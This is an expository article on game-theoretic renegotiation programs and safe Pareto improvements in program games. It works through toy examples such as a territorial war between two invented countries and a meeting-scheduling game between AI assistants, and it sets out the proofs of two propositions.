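# Renegotiation programs and conditional fallbacks for avoiding costly disagreement

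## Costly disagreement between agents that can commit

A renegotiation program is a device from game theory for limiting the damage when bargaining breaks down. Each party fixes its demands in advance and adds a clause that applies if the demands clash. If the other side has added a matching clause, both parties take a less harmful outcome than the clash would have brought. The idea belongs to the study of agents that can make credible commitments, which others can check and rely on. States can do this to a degree through treaties and domestic law, as can the parties to smart contracts, which software executes automatically. Much of the recent work comes from researchers who expect that AI systems will one day negotiate with each other and inspect each other's code.

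### The Costly War game

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) illustrates the problem with two invented countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that have to divide a territory worth 100 units of utility. They can agree on any split. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with an expected utility of −50.

A payoff profile lists what each party gets, with Aliceland first. For example, (60, 40) is a split in Aliceland's favour, and (−50, −50) is war, which is also the disagreement outcome, the one that follows when the parties reach no deal. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. Moving from war to (60, 40) is a Pareto improvement, but moving from (60, 40) to (50, 50) is not, because Aliceland loses 10. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement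 on it is available, and here every split of the full 100 is efficient, from (100, 0) to (0, 100). Even total surrender is a Pareto improvement on war, since at (100, 0) Bobbesia gets 0 instead of −50.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton uses "the inefficiency puzzle of war" to describe the question of why intelligent, rational actors would fight when there is another outcome they all prefer. (AGIs are artificial general intelligences, hypothetical AI systems whose broad abilities match or exceed those of humans.) One answer is that each side acts on a forecast of what the other will do, and the two forecasts may be incompatible.

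Suppose the countries cannot talk before they commit, so each chooses its bargaining strategy without knowing the other's. Aliceland is considering an ultimatum that demands all of the territory on threat of war. It believes that with probability *p*, Bobbesia has committed to yield to exactly this ultimatum but claim everything against any softer strategy. With probability 1 − *p*, it believes Bobbesia has committed to the same ultimatum against Aliceland. Backing down gets Aliceland 0 in either case. The ultimatum has an expected payoff of 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is more than 0 whenever *p* is above one third. At *p* = 0.9, it is 85. If Aliceland's alternative were a guaranteed 50, the ultimatum would still be better whenever *p* is above two thirds.

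Aliceland can reasonably expect to meet the policy that gives way, since a sensible country might well choose a policy that extracts a lot from soft opponents and avoids war with hard ones. But Bobbesia can reason about Aliceland the same way. Then both issue ultimatums, each expecting 85, and both get −50. This is a bargaining failure, because the demands are incompatible and lead to an outcome that both countries like less than some available agreement.

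The countries might sometimes settle on an even split because the game is symmetric, but Macé and colleagues argue that the players' beliefs may not point there and that most real bargaining is not symmetric. Less extreme demands also lead to a clash, such as when each country holds out for 60. A country cannot protect itself by always adjusting its proposal to fit the other's, because the other could then demand any share it liked.

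### Programs that read each other

An ultimatum is the crudest kind of commitment. A conditional commitment makes an agent's action depend on what the other side has committed to, as in "I will disarm if you have bound yourself to disarm too". *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the program game, the standard model of such commitments.

A program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game. Each player submits a program that chooses their action in the base game. The players submit their programs simultaneously, and each program takes the text of the other as input and returns an action. If player 1 submits *p*₁ and player 2 submits *p*₂, the actions are *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁), and the players receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. By assumption, every program eventually halts when run against any other. A program can be software or a set of instructions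 that someone gives to a representative, so long as the other side can read the instructions and the representative has to follow them.

Tennenholtz's first result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect. Now let a player submit a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. McAfee had described this program in 1984, and it has since acquired the name CliqueBot. Macé and colleagues set it beside a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. The row player's payoff comes first:

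| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets 1 at best. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. A player also has reason to choose CliqueBot over DefectBot because, as the table shows, it does equally well against the first two programs and better against CliqueBot.

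Comparing program texts is brittle because one stray space would make two equivalent programs count as different. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with tools from provability logic. Bargaining, however, has a more serious problem than brittleness.

### What code-reading leaves unsolved

Tennenholtz's second result is more general. Programs can sustain in equilibrium any payoff profile that the players can produce in the base game and that gives each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. The construction resembles CliqueBot. Everyone submits the same text, which prescribes each player's part in the desired outcome and punishes anyone whose text differs.

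This helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the natural outcome to aim for, but it helps much less in the Costly War game. The worst Bobbesia can do to Aliceland is refuse every deal, which leaves Aliceland at −50. Every split of the territory gives both countries more than that, so every split has its own equilibrium. Aliceland can submit a program that accepts (60, 40) from an identical program and otherwise goes to war, and Bobbesia can submit one that does the same for (40, 60). Each program belongs to an equilibrium, but if the countries submit these two programs, they go to war because the texts differ.

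The countries could avoid this by first signing a joint commitment to one split, but only if both think that split is better than what they would get without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. In their version, a player who dares against a swerver gets 5 and the swerver gets 1, two swervers get 3 each, and two who dare get −9 each. Tossing a coin to decide who dares gives each player an expected payoff of 3. If both are confident that the other will swerve, both expect 5 without a deal and reject the coin toss. Similarly, in the Costly War game, two countries that each expect 85 will not find a division of 100 that satisfies them both. Asking the players what they expect may not help, because a player who wants the other to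 swerve has a reason to claim confidence whether or not it has any.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that programs can fail to agree even when they can read each other perfectly. Suppose two people each submit a program to act as their AI assistant and choose a meeting slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs pick different slots, both people get 0. The first person thinks the second will probably submit a yielding program, which picks slot 2 unless the other program's text is exactly "always slot 1", in which case it picks slot 1. Submitting "always slot 1" gets the first person 3 against the yielding program but 0 against the stubborn program "always slot 2", while accepting slot 2 gets 1 against either. If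 those are the only two possibilities, "always slot 1" has the higher expected payoff when the first person gives the yielding program more than a one-in-three chance. If the second person has the mirror-image belief, both submit stubborn programs and no meeting takes place.

Full access to the other side's code made no difference here, because "always slot 1" returns the same answer whatever it reads. The players made their mistake when they chose their programs, before either program read the other. The meeting would still have failed if both sides had submitted the yielding program. Neither program's text is the one that triggers a concession, so each would have kept to its own slot.

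Outside the model, an agent may also have to commit before it can check the other side's commitment. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verification is slow, both may lock in 60% before either learns what the other has done. (When each side also gains by committing first, the result is a commitment race.) DiGiovanni doubts that it would be enough for an agent to demand 60% but withdraw the demand on discovering a clash. If others know that an agent will withdraw, they have a reason to make high demands, and an agent that foresees this may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

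### Equilibrium with beliefs that may be wrong

Most work on program games looks for Nash equilibria, but this approach is awkward for studying bargaining failure. In the example of the two ultimatums, Aliceland would have backed down and taken 0 instead of −50 if it had known Bobbesia's program. The pair of ultimatums is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and an analysis confined to Nash equilibria would leave it out. Assuming Nash equilibrium means assuming that each side is already right about the other's program, and therefore that the players have solved the coordination problem whose failure is under study.

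DiGiovanni and colleagues use a looser concept called subjective equilibrium. Each player *i* has a belief *β*ᵢ, a probability distribution over the programs the other player might submit. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program gives it the highest expected payoff according to its own belief. The beliefs don't have to be accurate or agree with each other. The clash of ultimatums is a subjective equilibrium at *p* = 0.9, because each country is doing the best it can given its own belief. The concept also suits very capable agents. Macé and colleagues point out that there may be no single rational way to act in such interactions. Even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different prior beliefs or reason differently with limited computation.

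Subjective equilibrium is so loose that it rules out very little. With enough freedom to choose the beliefs, one can justify almost any program that is not plainly inferior to another, so it means little that a program appears in some subjective equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim for a stronger result. They construct modified programs and try to prove that a player would like the modified version at least as much as the original under every belief that meets certain conditions. Such a result covers both good and bad forecasters, and its value depends on how reasonable the conditions are.

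### Replacing the war and keeping the demands

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed a way to improve on a bad default without first agreeing on what the default would be. In their setting, principals delegate a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties play a game that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In an example from Macé and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory commit to a lottery instead, and each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. This assumes that both know those chances. In the Costly War game with even odds, the lottery is worth (50, 50), compared with (−50, −50) for the war. If the countries' demands are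 compatible, the lottery never takes place and nothing changes. If the demands clash, both countries gain 100. Neither has to give up its forecast to see the benefit. Aliceland, still 90% sure that Bobbesia will give way, now values its ultimatum at 95 instead of 85, and the same is true for Bobbesia and its own ultimatum.

That calculation assumes that both countries' demands stay fixed and that they have already agreed on the same lottery. A country deciding alone can't assume either. Aliceland might worry that Bobbesia will bargain harder against an opponent that has agreed to soften the consequences of a clash. The countries might also want different lotteries, with the militarily stronger one insisting on odds that match the likely course of the war and the weaker one accepting only a fair coin. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to build such a replacement into each side's own commitment,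 using renegotiation programs. They have to show when a self-interested party would include one, given its beliefs about the other side, and how much of the loss from a clash it would then avoid.

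## The renegotiation clause, step by step, and when it is safe

A renegotiation program consists of a default program, which the player would have submitted anyway, and a clause that specifies what the player would accept instead of a bad result. DiGiovanni and colleagues write it as an eight-line routine, Algorithm 1.

### Renegotiation functions

The clause takes the form of a renegotiation function, written *rn*. Its input is an action profile, which lists one action for each player, and its output is the action profile that the player proposes to play instead. The function must meet two conditions:

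- For every action profile *a*, each player's payoff from *rn*(*a*) is at least as high as that player's payoff from *a*.
- For at least one action profile, at least one player's payoff from the replacement is strictly higher.

Under the first condition, the replacement never leaves any player worse off. The second excludes functions that change nothing. A player has to write the whole function before anyone knows which outcome will occur, so it covers successful deals as well as clashes. But it can't change the payoffs of an efficient deal. If *a* is efficient, any outcome that gives one player more gives another less, so by the first condition *rn*(*a*) must give every player the same payoff as *a*.

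The meeting example from the previous section, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Scheduling Game, is small enough to write out a whole renegotiation function. They suggest one that replaces every mismatch with (Slot 3, Slot 3), and it can leave the three matches as they are. The first person's slot and payoff come first:

| Outcome before renegotiation | Payoffs | Replacement | New payoffs |
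|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick Slot 1 | 3, 1 | None | 3, 1 |
| Both pick Slot 2 | 1, 3 | None | 1, 3 |
| Both pick Slot 3 | 1, 1 | None | 1, 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0, 0 | (Slot 3, Slot 3) | 1, 1 |

Six of the nine action profiles are mismatches, and in each one both people now get 1 instead of 0. Slot 3 is not efficient, since Slot 1 would give the first person 3 and still give the second person 1. But Slot 3 favours neither person, so both might be willing to propose it.

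### The eight lines

In plain words, each player's copy of Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

```
Input: the other player's program
1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      â = the actions the two defaults take against each other
3      if both renegotiation functions return the same profile for â:
4          play own part of that profile
5      else:
6          play own part of â
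7  else:
8      run own default on the other program and play the result
```

Line 1 checks whether the other program's text follows the same template. The default and the renegotiation function can differ, so two players can submit very different programs that still pass each other's check. CliqueBot also inspects the other program's text, but it accepts only an exact copy of itself.

Line 2 computes what would have happened if neither player had used a clause. It runs each default program with the other default program as input. The resulting action profile is *â*. If line 2 ran the other player's whole renegotiation program instead, that program's own line 2 would run the first program again, and the calculation would never end. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this loop by requiring that a default program not itself be a renegotiation program.

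The other reason is that some defaults react to the exact text they read. The yielding program, for example, gives up Slot 2 only if the other program's text is exactly "always Slot 1". Suppose the first person's default is "always Slot 1", the second person's is the yielding program, and both people add clauses. Line 2 gives the yielding program the bare text "always Slot 1", so it picks Slot 1 and they meet there, as they would have without clauses. If the yielding program had read the longer text with the clause attached, the text would not have matched exactly, and the program would have picked Slot 2.

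Line 3 compares the two proposals for the outcome that the defaults would have produced. The renegotiation functions don't have to agree on any other outcome. For example, if the defaults lead to (Slot 1, Slot 2), it doesn't matter if one person's function sends the mismatch (Slot 1, Slot 3) to Slot 1 while the other's sends it to Slot 3. If the proposals match, each program plays its own part of the agreed profile (line 4); otherwise, each plays what its default would have played against the other default (line 6). If the opponent has no renegotiation clause, the default reads the opponent's actual program and responds as it normally would (line 8).

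### Running the Scheduling Game

Let the first person's default be "always Slot 1" and the second person's "always Slot 2". The first person adds a clause that sends every mismatch to Slot 3, and keeps it in all three runs:

| The second person's clause | Lines that decide the result | Slots played | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends mismatches to Slot 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 and 3 | 1, 1 |
| Sends mismatches to Slot 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |
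| None | 1, 8 | 1 and 2 | 0, 0 |

When the clauses match, each program recognises the other and finds that the defaults would clash at (Slot 1, Slot 2). It then finds that both functions return (Slot 3, Slot 3), so it plays Slot 3 without either person having withdrawn a demand.

In the run with mismatched clauses, the first person would get 1 from a meeting at either Slot 2 or Slot 3, so they would have lost nothing by accepting the second person's proposal. Both still get 0, because line 3 checks only whether the two proposals are identical, not whether a player would have been content with the other's proposal.

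In the run with only one clause, the first person's program reaches line 8 and plays Slot 1. The result is the same as without the clause, but only because "always Slot 2" returns the same answer whatever program it is given. A one-sided clause can hurt the first person when the opponent's program reacts to the text of theirs. Suppose the second person submits the yielding program without a clause. The first person gets 3 with a plain "always Slot 1", but 0 with the clause attached, because the text no longer matches and the yielding program picks Slot 2. The no-punishment assumption rules out opponents like this. It is the belief that others will not treat a player worse for having added the clause, and it matters for whether an agent would add the clause unprompted.

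The routine extends to larger groups, but DiGiovanni and colleagues then require every program to have a renegotiation clause and every function to return the same profile. If one of twenty negotiating countries had no clause or proposed a different profile, the other nineteen would go back to their defaults.

### A fallback that is still a fight

In the Scheduling Game, the fallback is an agreement, because the two people meet. The definition of a renegotiation function doesn't require the fallback to be an agreement. DiGiovanni gives an example in which it is a milder form of conflict.

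Two AI systems, A and B, are negotiating over which values to give a successor superintelligence. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time. A's default demands a 50% share of the successor's values no matter what. B's default demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The two demands add up to 130%, so without renegotiation clauses the device goes off.

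Now both sides add a clause. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so the demands still clash. But in their clauses, both sides propose the same replacement for the doomsday outcome, in which both attempt a takeover and nobody uses a doomsday device. Because the proposals match, a struggle for power replaces the destruction of everything. The struggle may be very costly, and both sides might have preferred any of several ways of dividing the successor's values. It still qualifies as a fallback because each side likes it at least as much as doomsday.

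A fallback of this kind may be easier to find than a compromise. A and B disagree about what share each should have, and a proposal to split the values 65 to 35 would reopen that disagreement. They can agree to leave out the doomsday device without settling that question. However, much of the loss from the failed negotiation remains.

DiGiovanni also describes simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but, if bargaining fails, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent, but cautions that there are important differences. Both methods settle the dispute through a less destructive contest rather than a compromise.

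### The formal definition and Proposition 1

So far the word "safe" has rested on examples. To define it, DiGiovanni and colleagues consider a transformation *f* that turns the players' original programs into new ones. Write *p* = (*p*₁, *p*₂) for the original pair and *U*ᵢ(*p*) for player *i*'s payoff when the players submit that pair. The transformed pair is *f*(*p*) = (*f*₁(*p*₁), *f*₂(*p*₂)). The transformation is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if:

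- for every pair *p* that the players might have submitted, *U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for each player *i*; and
- for at least one pair, the inequality is strict for at least one player.

Each player's new program depends only on that player's own original program, so a player can apply its half of the transformation without knowing what the other had planned. The definition also doesn't use probabilities. The improvement must hold for every pair of programs, including foolish ones, so two players with opposite forecasts can both confirm that a transformation is an SPI.

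By Proposition 1, any renegotiation function *rn* produces an SPI. The SPI is the transformation *f* in which each player's *f*ᵢ places the original program *p*ᵢ inside Algorithm 1 as the default, with *rn* as the clause.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this in one sentence, by pointing to the definitions. The argument behind that sentence is a walk through the algorithm. Take any original pair *p*, and let *a*(*p*) be the actions it would have produced. After the transformation both programs have clauses, so both pass line 1. The defaults are the original programs, so in line 2 both compute *â* = *a*(*p*). Both players use the same *rn*, so the proposals in line 3 are bound to match. In line 4 the players carry out *rn*(*a*(*p*)). Writing *u* for the payoffs in the base game, and ⪰ for "at least as high for every player", this gives

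*U*(*f*(*p*)) = *u*(*rn*(*a*(*p*))) ⪰ *u*(*a*(*p*)) = *U*(*p*).

The middle step is the first condition in the definition of a renegotiation function. The second condition guarantees that *rn* makes at least one action profile strictly better for some player. If the original programs simply play that profile, the transformation makes that player strictly better off, which satisfies the strict part of the SPI definition.

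The proof is immediate because the definition of a renegotiation function already requires what an SPI needs, so Algorithm 1 only has to carry the improvement over from outcomes to programs. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't help players choose between renegotiation functions. In the Scheduling Game, a function that sends every mismatch to Slot 1 produces an SPI when both players use it, and the same is true for Slot 2 and Slot 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the choice between such functions the SPI selection problem. One response is to let players propose sets of acceptable outcomes instead of a single outcome.

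### What safety rests on

Inside the model, Proposition 1 has no exceptions. Anyone who wanted to use such a clause in a real negotiation would have to make sure that the following things hold:

- *The defaults stay the same.* The proposition compares *f*(*p*) with *p*. It gives no assurance about a player who chooses a different *p* because a clause is available. In the doomsday example, suppose B would have demanded only 50% if clauses had not existed, and demands 80% because a clash has become cheaper. A then faces a struggle for power where it would have had half of the successor's values. DiGiovanni accordingly makes it a condition of the example that A and B demand 50% and 80% whether or not the other side has a clause.
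- *The proposals are identical.* If they differ, line 6 returns both players to their defaults. Nobody ends up worse off than under the defaults, but nobody gains. The comparison in line 3 is still a protection, because a party that laid down its arms for a truce the other side had not accepted could end up worse off than in the war.
- *The fallback is an improvement by every player's own payoffs.* It isn't enough that an outside observer, or the other player, considers it one. If the first person in the Scheduling Game would rather miss the meeting than attend at Slot 3, a clause that sends mismatches to Slot 3 makes that person worse off.
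- *Line 2 gives the right answer.* The players need to know what the defaults would have done against each other, which is a fact about something that never happens.
- *Every program halts.* DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the usual halting assumption to the transformed programs. Two programs that each wait for the other's answer would produce no action at all, and there would be no default outcome to improve on.

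The lottery in place of war shows how the condition on payoffs can fail. Macé and colleagues require each side's chance of winning to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In the Costly War game, a mistake about the odds would matter little, because war leaves each country at −50 and even the loser of a lottery gets 0. The requirement matters more when war is less destructive.

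Suppose the winner of a war takes the whole territory, worth 100, and each country loses 20 by fighting. Both countries have adopted clauses that replace war with a fair coin toss. If each would win the war half the time, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each and the coin toss is worth 50, so both gain 20. But if Aliceland would win 80% of the time, war is worth 60 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. The coin toss still gives each 50, so Aliceland loses 10 by using the clause. The coin toss is not a Pareto improvement on this war, and Proposition 1 does not apply to it. A lottery that gave Aliceland an 80% chance of winning would be a Pareto improvement, since it is worth 80 to Aliceland and 20 to Bobbesia.

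The countries can choose the right lottery only if they agree on the odds. If each believes it would win 80% of the time, each values war at 60 and rejects any lottery that gives it less than a 60% chance of the territory. No lottery gives both countries a 60% chance. Let *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ be each country's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let *c* be the damage war does to each. A lottery that both consider at least as good as war exists only if 100(*q*ₐ + *q*ᵦ − 1) ≤ 2*c*. The left side measures the countries' joint overconfidence, and the right side is the total damage from war. In this example, the left side is 60 and the right side is 40. These clauses are therefore most dependable when war is most destructive, because the countries can then make larger errors in valuing war and still find a lottery they both accept.

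With simulated conflict, the countries would not have to agree on the odds in advance, but they would have to agree on a simulator, and a country that expected to do badly in the simulation could object to the simulator's assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming complete information, which means every player knows everyone's payoffs. They think it should be possible to construct SPIs for players with private information too, but leave that to later work.

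A mistake about the defaults causes a different failure. Suppose B's doomsday threat is a bluff, and B's default would settle for 50% if A refused to give more. In a program game this does no harm, because line 2 runs the two defaults, which reach an even split, so there is no clash to replace. But suppose the central server cannot read the programs and has only each side's announcement. It records a demand for 80% backed by a doomsday device, treats the negotiation as failed, and puts the fallback into effect. A then has to fight for a share that B would have conceded.

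The scheme therefore depends on being able to inspect defaults. DiGiovanni says this requires precisely verifying counterfactual behaviour, meaning how one side's commitment would have responded to other commitments, and hopes to find versions that don't require it. Token games are one attempt to avoid having to read code. In these, the parties play a substitute game and apply its result to the real one.

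### Why compare with this default?

Even when all of these conditions hold, an SPI only guarantees that the players do at least as well as they would have done under their original strategies. In *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld asks why that comparison should settle what to do. As DiGiovanni summarises the problem, finding an SPI on a particular space of original strategies doesn't explain why anyone should use it instead of a strategy from another space.

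The problem arises in Oesterheld and Conitzer's delegation setting. Call the true game Γ, and let Π be the unknown way the representatives would play any game the principals gave them. The principals can tell the representatives to play Γ or a substitute game Γˢ with different actions or payoffs. The substitute is an SPI if, for every Π that meets some mild assumptions, everyone does at least as well when the representatives play Γˢ as when they play Γ. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the comparison between Γˢ and Γ, not between Γˢ and some third game Γ* that the principals could have chosen.

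A numerical version of the Scheduling Game illustrates the gap. Suppose the first person expects the two assistants, bargaining as they see fit, to be equally likely to settle on Slot 1, settle on Slot 2 or clash. The default is then worth (3 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 1.33, to the first person. The SPI replaces the clash with Slot 3, which raises this to about 1.67 and would help whatever the three chances were. But if the first person could also order the assistant to insist on Slot 1, and thinks the other assistant would give in with probability 0.7, that order is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The first person can therefore accept that the SPI beats the default and still reject it, because insisting on Slot 1 is better than both.

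DiGiovanni proposes to close the gap with a transformation that is an SPI for any space of original programs, and presents the 2025 paper on program games as an attempt to find one. Its original programs can be any conditional commitments, so no particular way of bargaining is privileged as the default. If the first person prefers to insist on Slot 1, that becomes the default, and the transformation adds a clause to it. Suppose the second person has a matching clause that sends clashes to Slot 3, and the chance that the other assistant gives in stays at 0.7. Insisting is then worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, compared with 2.1 without the clauses. If someone points to a better strategy that has no clause, the players can add one to that strategy too.

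The two frameworks differ less than this may suggest. According to DiGiovanni, Oesterheld said in personal communication that the original definition of an SPI was meant to allow more general strategy spaces. Oesterheld and Conitzer also noted that one of their main theorems would still hold if representatives received instructions other than a game to play. Oesterheld discusses a separate response to the gap, called decision factorization, in which an agent first decides whether to adopt the SPI and only then decides what other commitments to make. This order matters most for surrogate goals, where an agent gives its successor an additional goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent cares about.

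The move to arbitrary programs leaves two questions open. One is whether each player would choose to add the clause. DiGiovanni treats this as distinct from Oesterheld's question, because a player can decline to make a change even if everyone would be better off once all had made it. Program games also have no separate stage in which the players jointly adopt the transformation. Each player submits a program, with or without a clause.

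The other question is which clause to choose. Proposition 1 only compares programs that have a clause with programs that have none, because a default program cannot itself be a renegotiation program, so it does not rank one clause against another. Suppose the first person is confident that the defaults will clash and that the second person's clause will propose either Slot 1, with probability *q*, or Slot 3. Proposing Slot 1 is then worth 3*q* to the first person, and proposing Slot 3 is worth 1 − *q*, so Slot 1 is the better proposal whenever *q* is above one quarter. If the second person reasons the same way and proposes Slot 2, they miss the meeting even though both have clauses.

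## Why an agent would add the clause on its own initiative

By Proposition 1, no player is worse off if all of them add the same clause. But a player might still not prefer beforehand to add one, because it controls only its own program and doesn't know whether the other player's will have a clause. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, what is good for both players differs from what each prefers to do.

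A joint agreement would avoid part of the problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players make binding commitments together before they play, so a player who signs knows that the other has signed too. In a program game, a player may be the only one who added a clause.

### The worry about bargaining power

The model attaches no penalty to adding a clause, and by definition a renegotiation function never replaces an outcome with a worse one. DiGiovanni and colleagues say the reason a player might still leave the clause out is fear of losing bargaining power.

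Suppose Aliceland's default in the Costly War game demands half of the territory. Bobbesia submits a program that has no clause. It accepts an even split if Aliceland's program has no clause either, and demands everything if Aliceland's program has one. Aliceland gets 50 without a clause and −50 with one, because the clause can't replace the war unless Bobbesia's program also has one. Adding the clause therefore loses Aliceland 100, even though the clause never takes effect. Bobbesia also loses 100, so its program would be an odd one to submit.

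### The no-punishment assumption

DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude programs like Bobbesia's with an assumption about what players believe, their Assumption 4. Take player 1's point of view. Let *d*₁ be a default program, and let *r*₁ be a renegotiation program with *d*₁ as its default. Let *p*₂ be any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit, and suppose that *r*₁ and *p*₂ would not renegotiate with each other, either because *p*₂ has no clause or because the two proposals differ. Player 1's beliefs satisfy the no-punishment assumption if:

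- *p*₂(*r*₁) = *p*₂(*d*₁). Player 2's program takes the same action whether or not player 1's default comes with a clause.
- *d*₁(*p*₂) = *d*₁(*d*₂), whenever *p*₂ is a renegotiation program with default *d*₂ and *d*₁ is a program that player 1 would use in a subjective equilibrium. Player 1's own default takes the same action whether or not player 2's default comes with a clause.

The condition on player 2's program only restricts programs without a clause. A program with a clause satisfies it automatically, because it plays *d*₂(*d*₁) whether player 1 has a clause with a different proposal (line 6 of Algorithm 1) or no clause (line 8).

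The condition on player 1's own default is easier to overlook, because "punishment" suggests something that the other side does. The proof needs both.

### Proposition 2 and its proof

Proposition 2 starts from a subjective equilibrium in which every player could have used a clause but at least one did not. In that equilibrium, player *i*'s program is *p*\*ᵢ and the players' beliefs are *β*. Now suppose players who already have a clause keep their programs, and each player *i* without one switches to the renegotiation program with default *p*\*ᵢ and clause *rn*, where *rn* can be any renegotiation function. If the beliefs satisfy the no-punishment assumption, the resulting programs *p*′ and the beliefs *β* also form a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each player's program is still a best choice given its original beliefs.

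The proof shows that *r*₁ does at least as well as *d*₁, the program player 1 used in the original equilibrium, against each program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. So *r*₁ also does at least as well on average, whatever probabilities player 1 assigns to those programs.

If *p*₂ has no clause, *r*₁ reaches line 8 and plays *d*₁(*p*₂), just as *d*₁ would have. Player 2's program plays *p*₂(*r*₁), which equals *p*₂(*d*₁) by the condition on *p*₂. Both actions, and so player 1's payoff, are the same as if player 1 had submitted *d*₁. Without that condition the argument would fail, because *p*₂ could be Bobbesia's program.

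Now suppose *p*₂ has a clause whose proposal doesn't match. Both programs reach line 6, and the outcome is *â* = (*d*₁(*d*₂), *d*₂(*d*₁)). If player 1 had submitted *d*₁ alone, player 2's program would have found no clause and played *d*₂(*d*₁), the same action. Player 1's program would have read player 2's full text, clause included, and played *d*₁(*p*₂), which equals *d*₁(*d*₂) by the condition on player 1's default. So player 1 again gets the same payoff with or without the clause.

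If the proposals match, the players get *rn*(*â*). Player 1 likes this at least as much as *â*, by the definition of a renegotiation function, and *â* is what *d*₁ would have achieved on its own, for the reason just given. In symbols,

*U*₁(*r*₁, *p*₂) = *u*₁(*rn*(*â*)) ≥ *u*₁(*â*) = *U*₁(*d*₁, *p*₂).

The last equality depends on the no-punishment assumption, even though both players have working clauses. By definition, a renegotiation function guarantees an improvement on the outcome the two defaults would produce against each other. But player 1 cares about improving on the outcome *d*₁ would produce against player 2's actual program, and these outcomes can differ.

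For example, suppose the first person's default in the Scheduling Game picks Slot 1 against programs with a clause and Slot 2 against programs without one. The second person submits "always Slot 1" with a clause that sends mismatches to Slot 3. If the first person submits the default alone, it picks Slot 1 because the second person's program has a clause. They meet there, and the first person gets 3. If the first person adds a matching clause, line 2 gives the default only the text "always Slot 1", without the second person's clause. The default then picks Slot 2, the clauses move both people to Slot 3, and the first person gets 1. The condition on player 1's own default excludes defaults like this.

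The proof for larger groups follows the same steps, but the assumption has to cover the reactions of all the other parties.

### When the clause makes no difference

Player 1 gains from a clause only if the defaults clash and player 2 has a matching clause. Against every other program, player 1 gets the same payoff with or without a clause, so the preference in Proposition 2 is weak. To conclude that players will use clauses, DiGiovanni and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses the program with the clause. They find it plausible that players prefer strategies with more opportunities for coordination, all else equal.

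Suppose player 1 gives probability *q* to a clash in which a matching clause would raise its payoff by *g*. Adding the clause is then worth *qg* in expectation, so player 1 strictly prefers to add it whenever *q* is above zero. In the Costly War game, replacing war with a fair lottery raises each country's payoff by 100, so even a 1% chance of a matching clash makes the clause worth 1 unit. A player can leave out the clause in a subjective equilibrium only if it is certain that no clause would ever help it.

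But if each player is certain that the other has no clause, neither expects to gain by adding one, and both can leave it out indefinitely. With the tie-breaking rule, both add clauses anyway. The same rule leads a player who expects to meet only DefectBots to submit CliqueBot instead of DefectBot.

The rule is reasonable if adding a clause takes no effort, as the model assumes. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the theory could inform climate negotiations, in which countries might write bills whose terms depend on other countries' bills. A government would have to draft such a clause and get it through a legislature. If that work lowers its payoff by *k*, the clause is worth adding only when *qg* is greater than *k*, so a government that is certain nobody else will have a clause would not add one. Otherwise, high stakes favour the clause, because *g* grows with the damage from a clash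 and there is no obvious reason for *k* to grow with it.

### Which risks the result removes

In the 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni lists three risks that might put an agent off a safe Pareto improvement:

- Others who join the scheme might bargain harder because the agent has joined.
- Others who stay out of the scheme might bargain harder against an agent that has joined.
- The parties might insist on different improvements and fail to agree on any.

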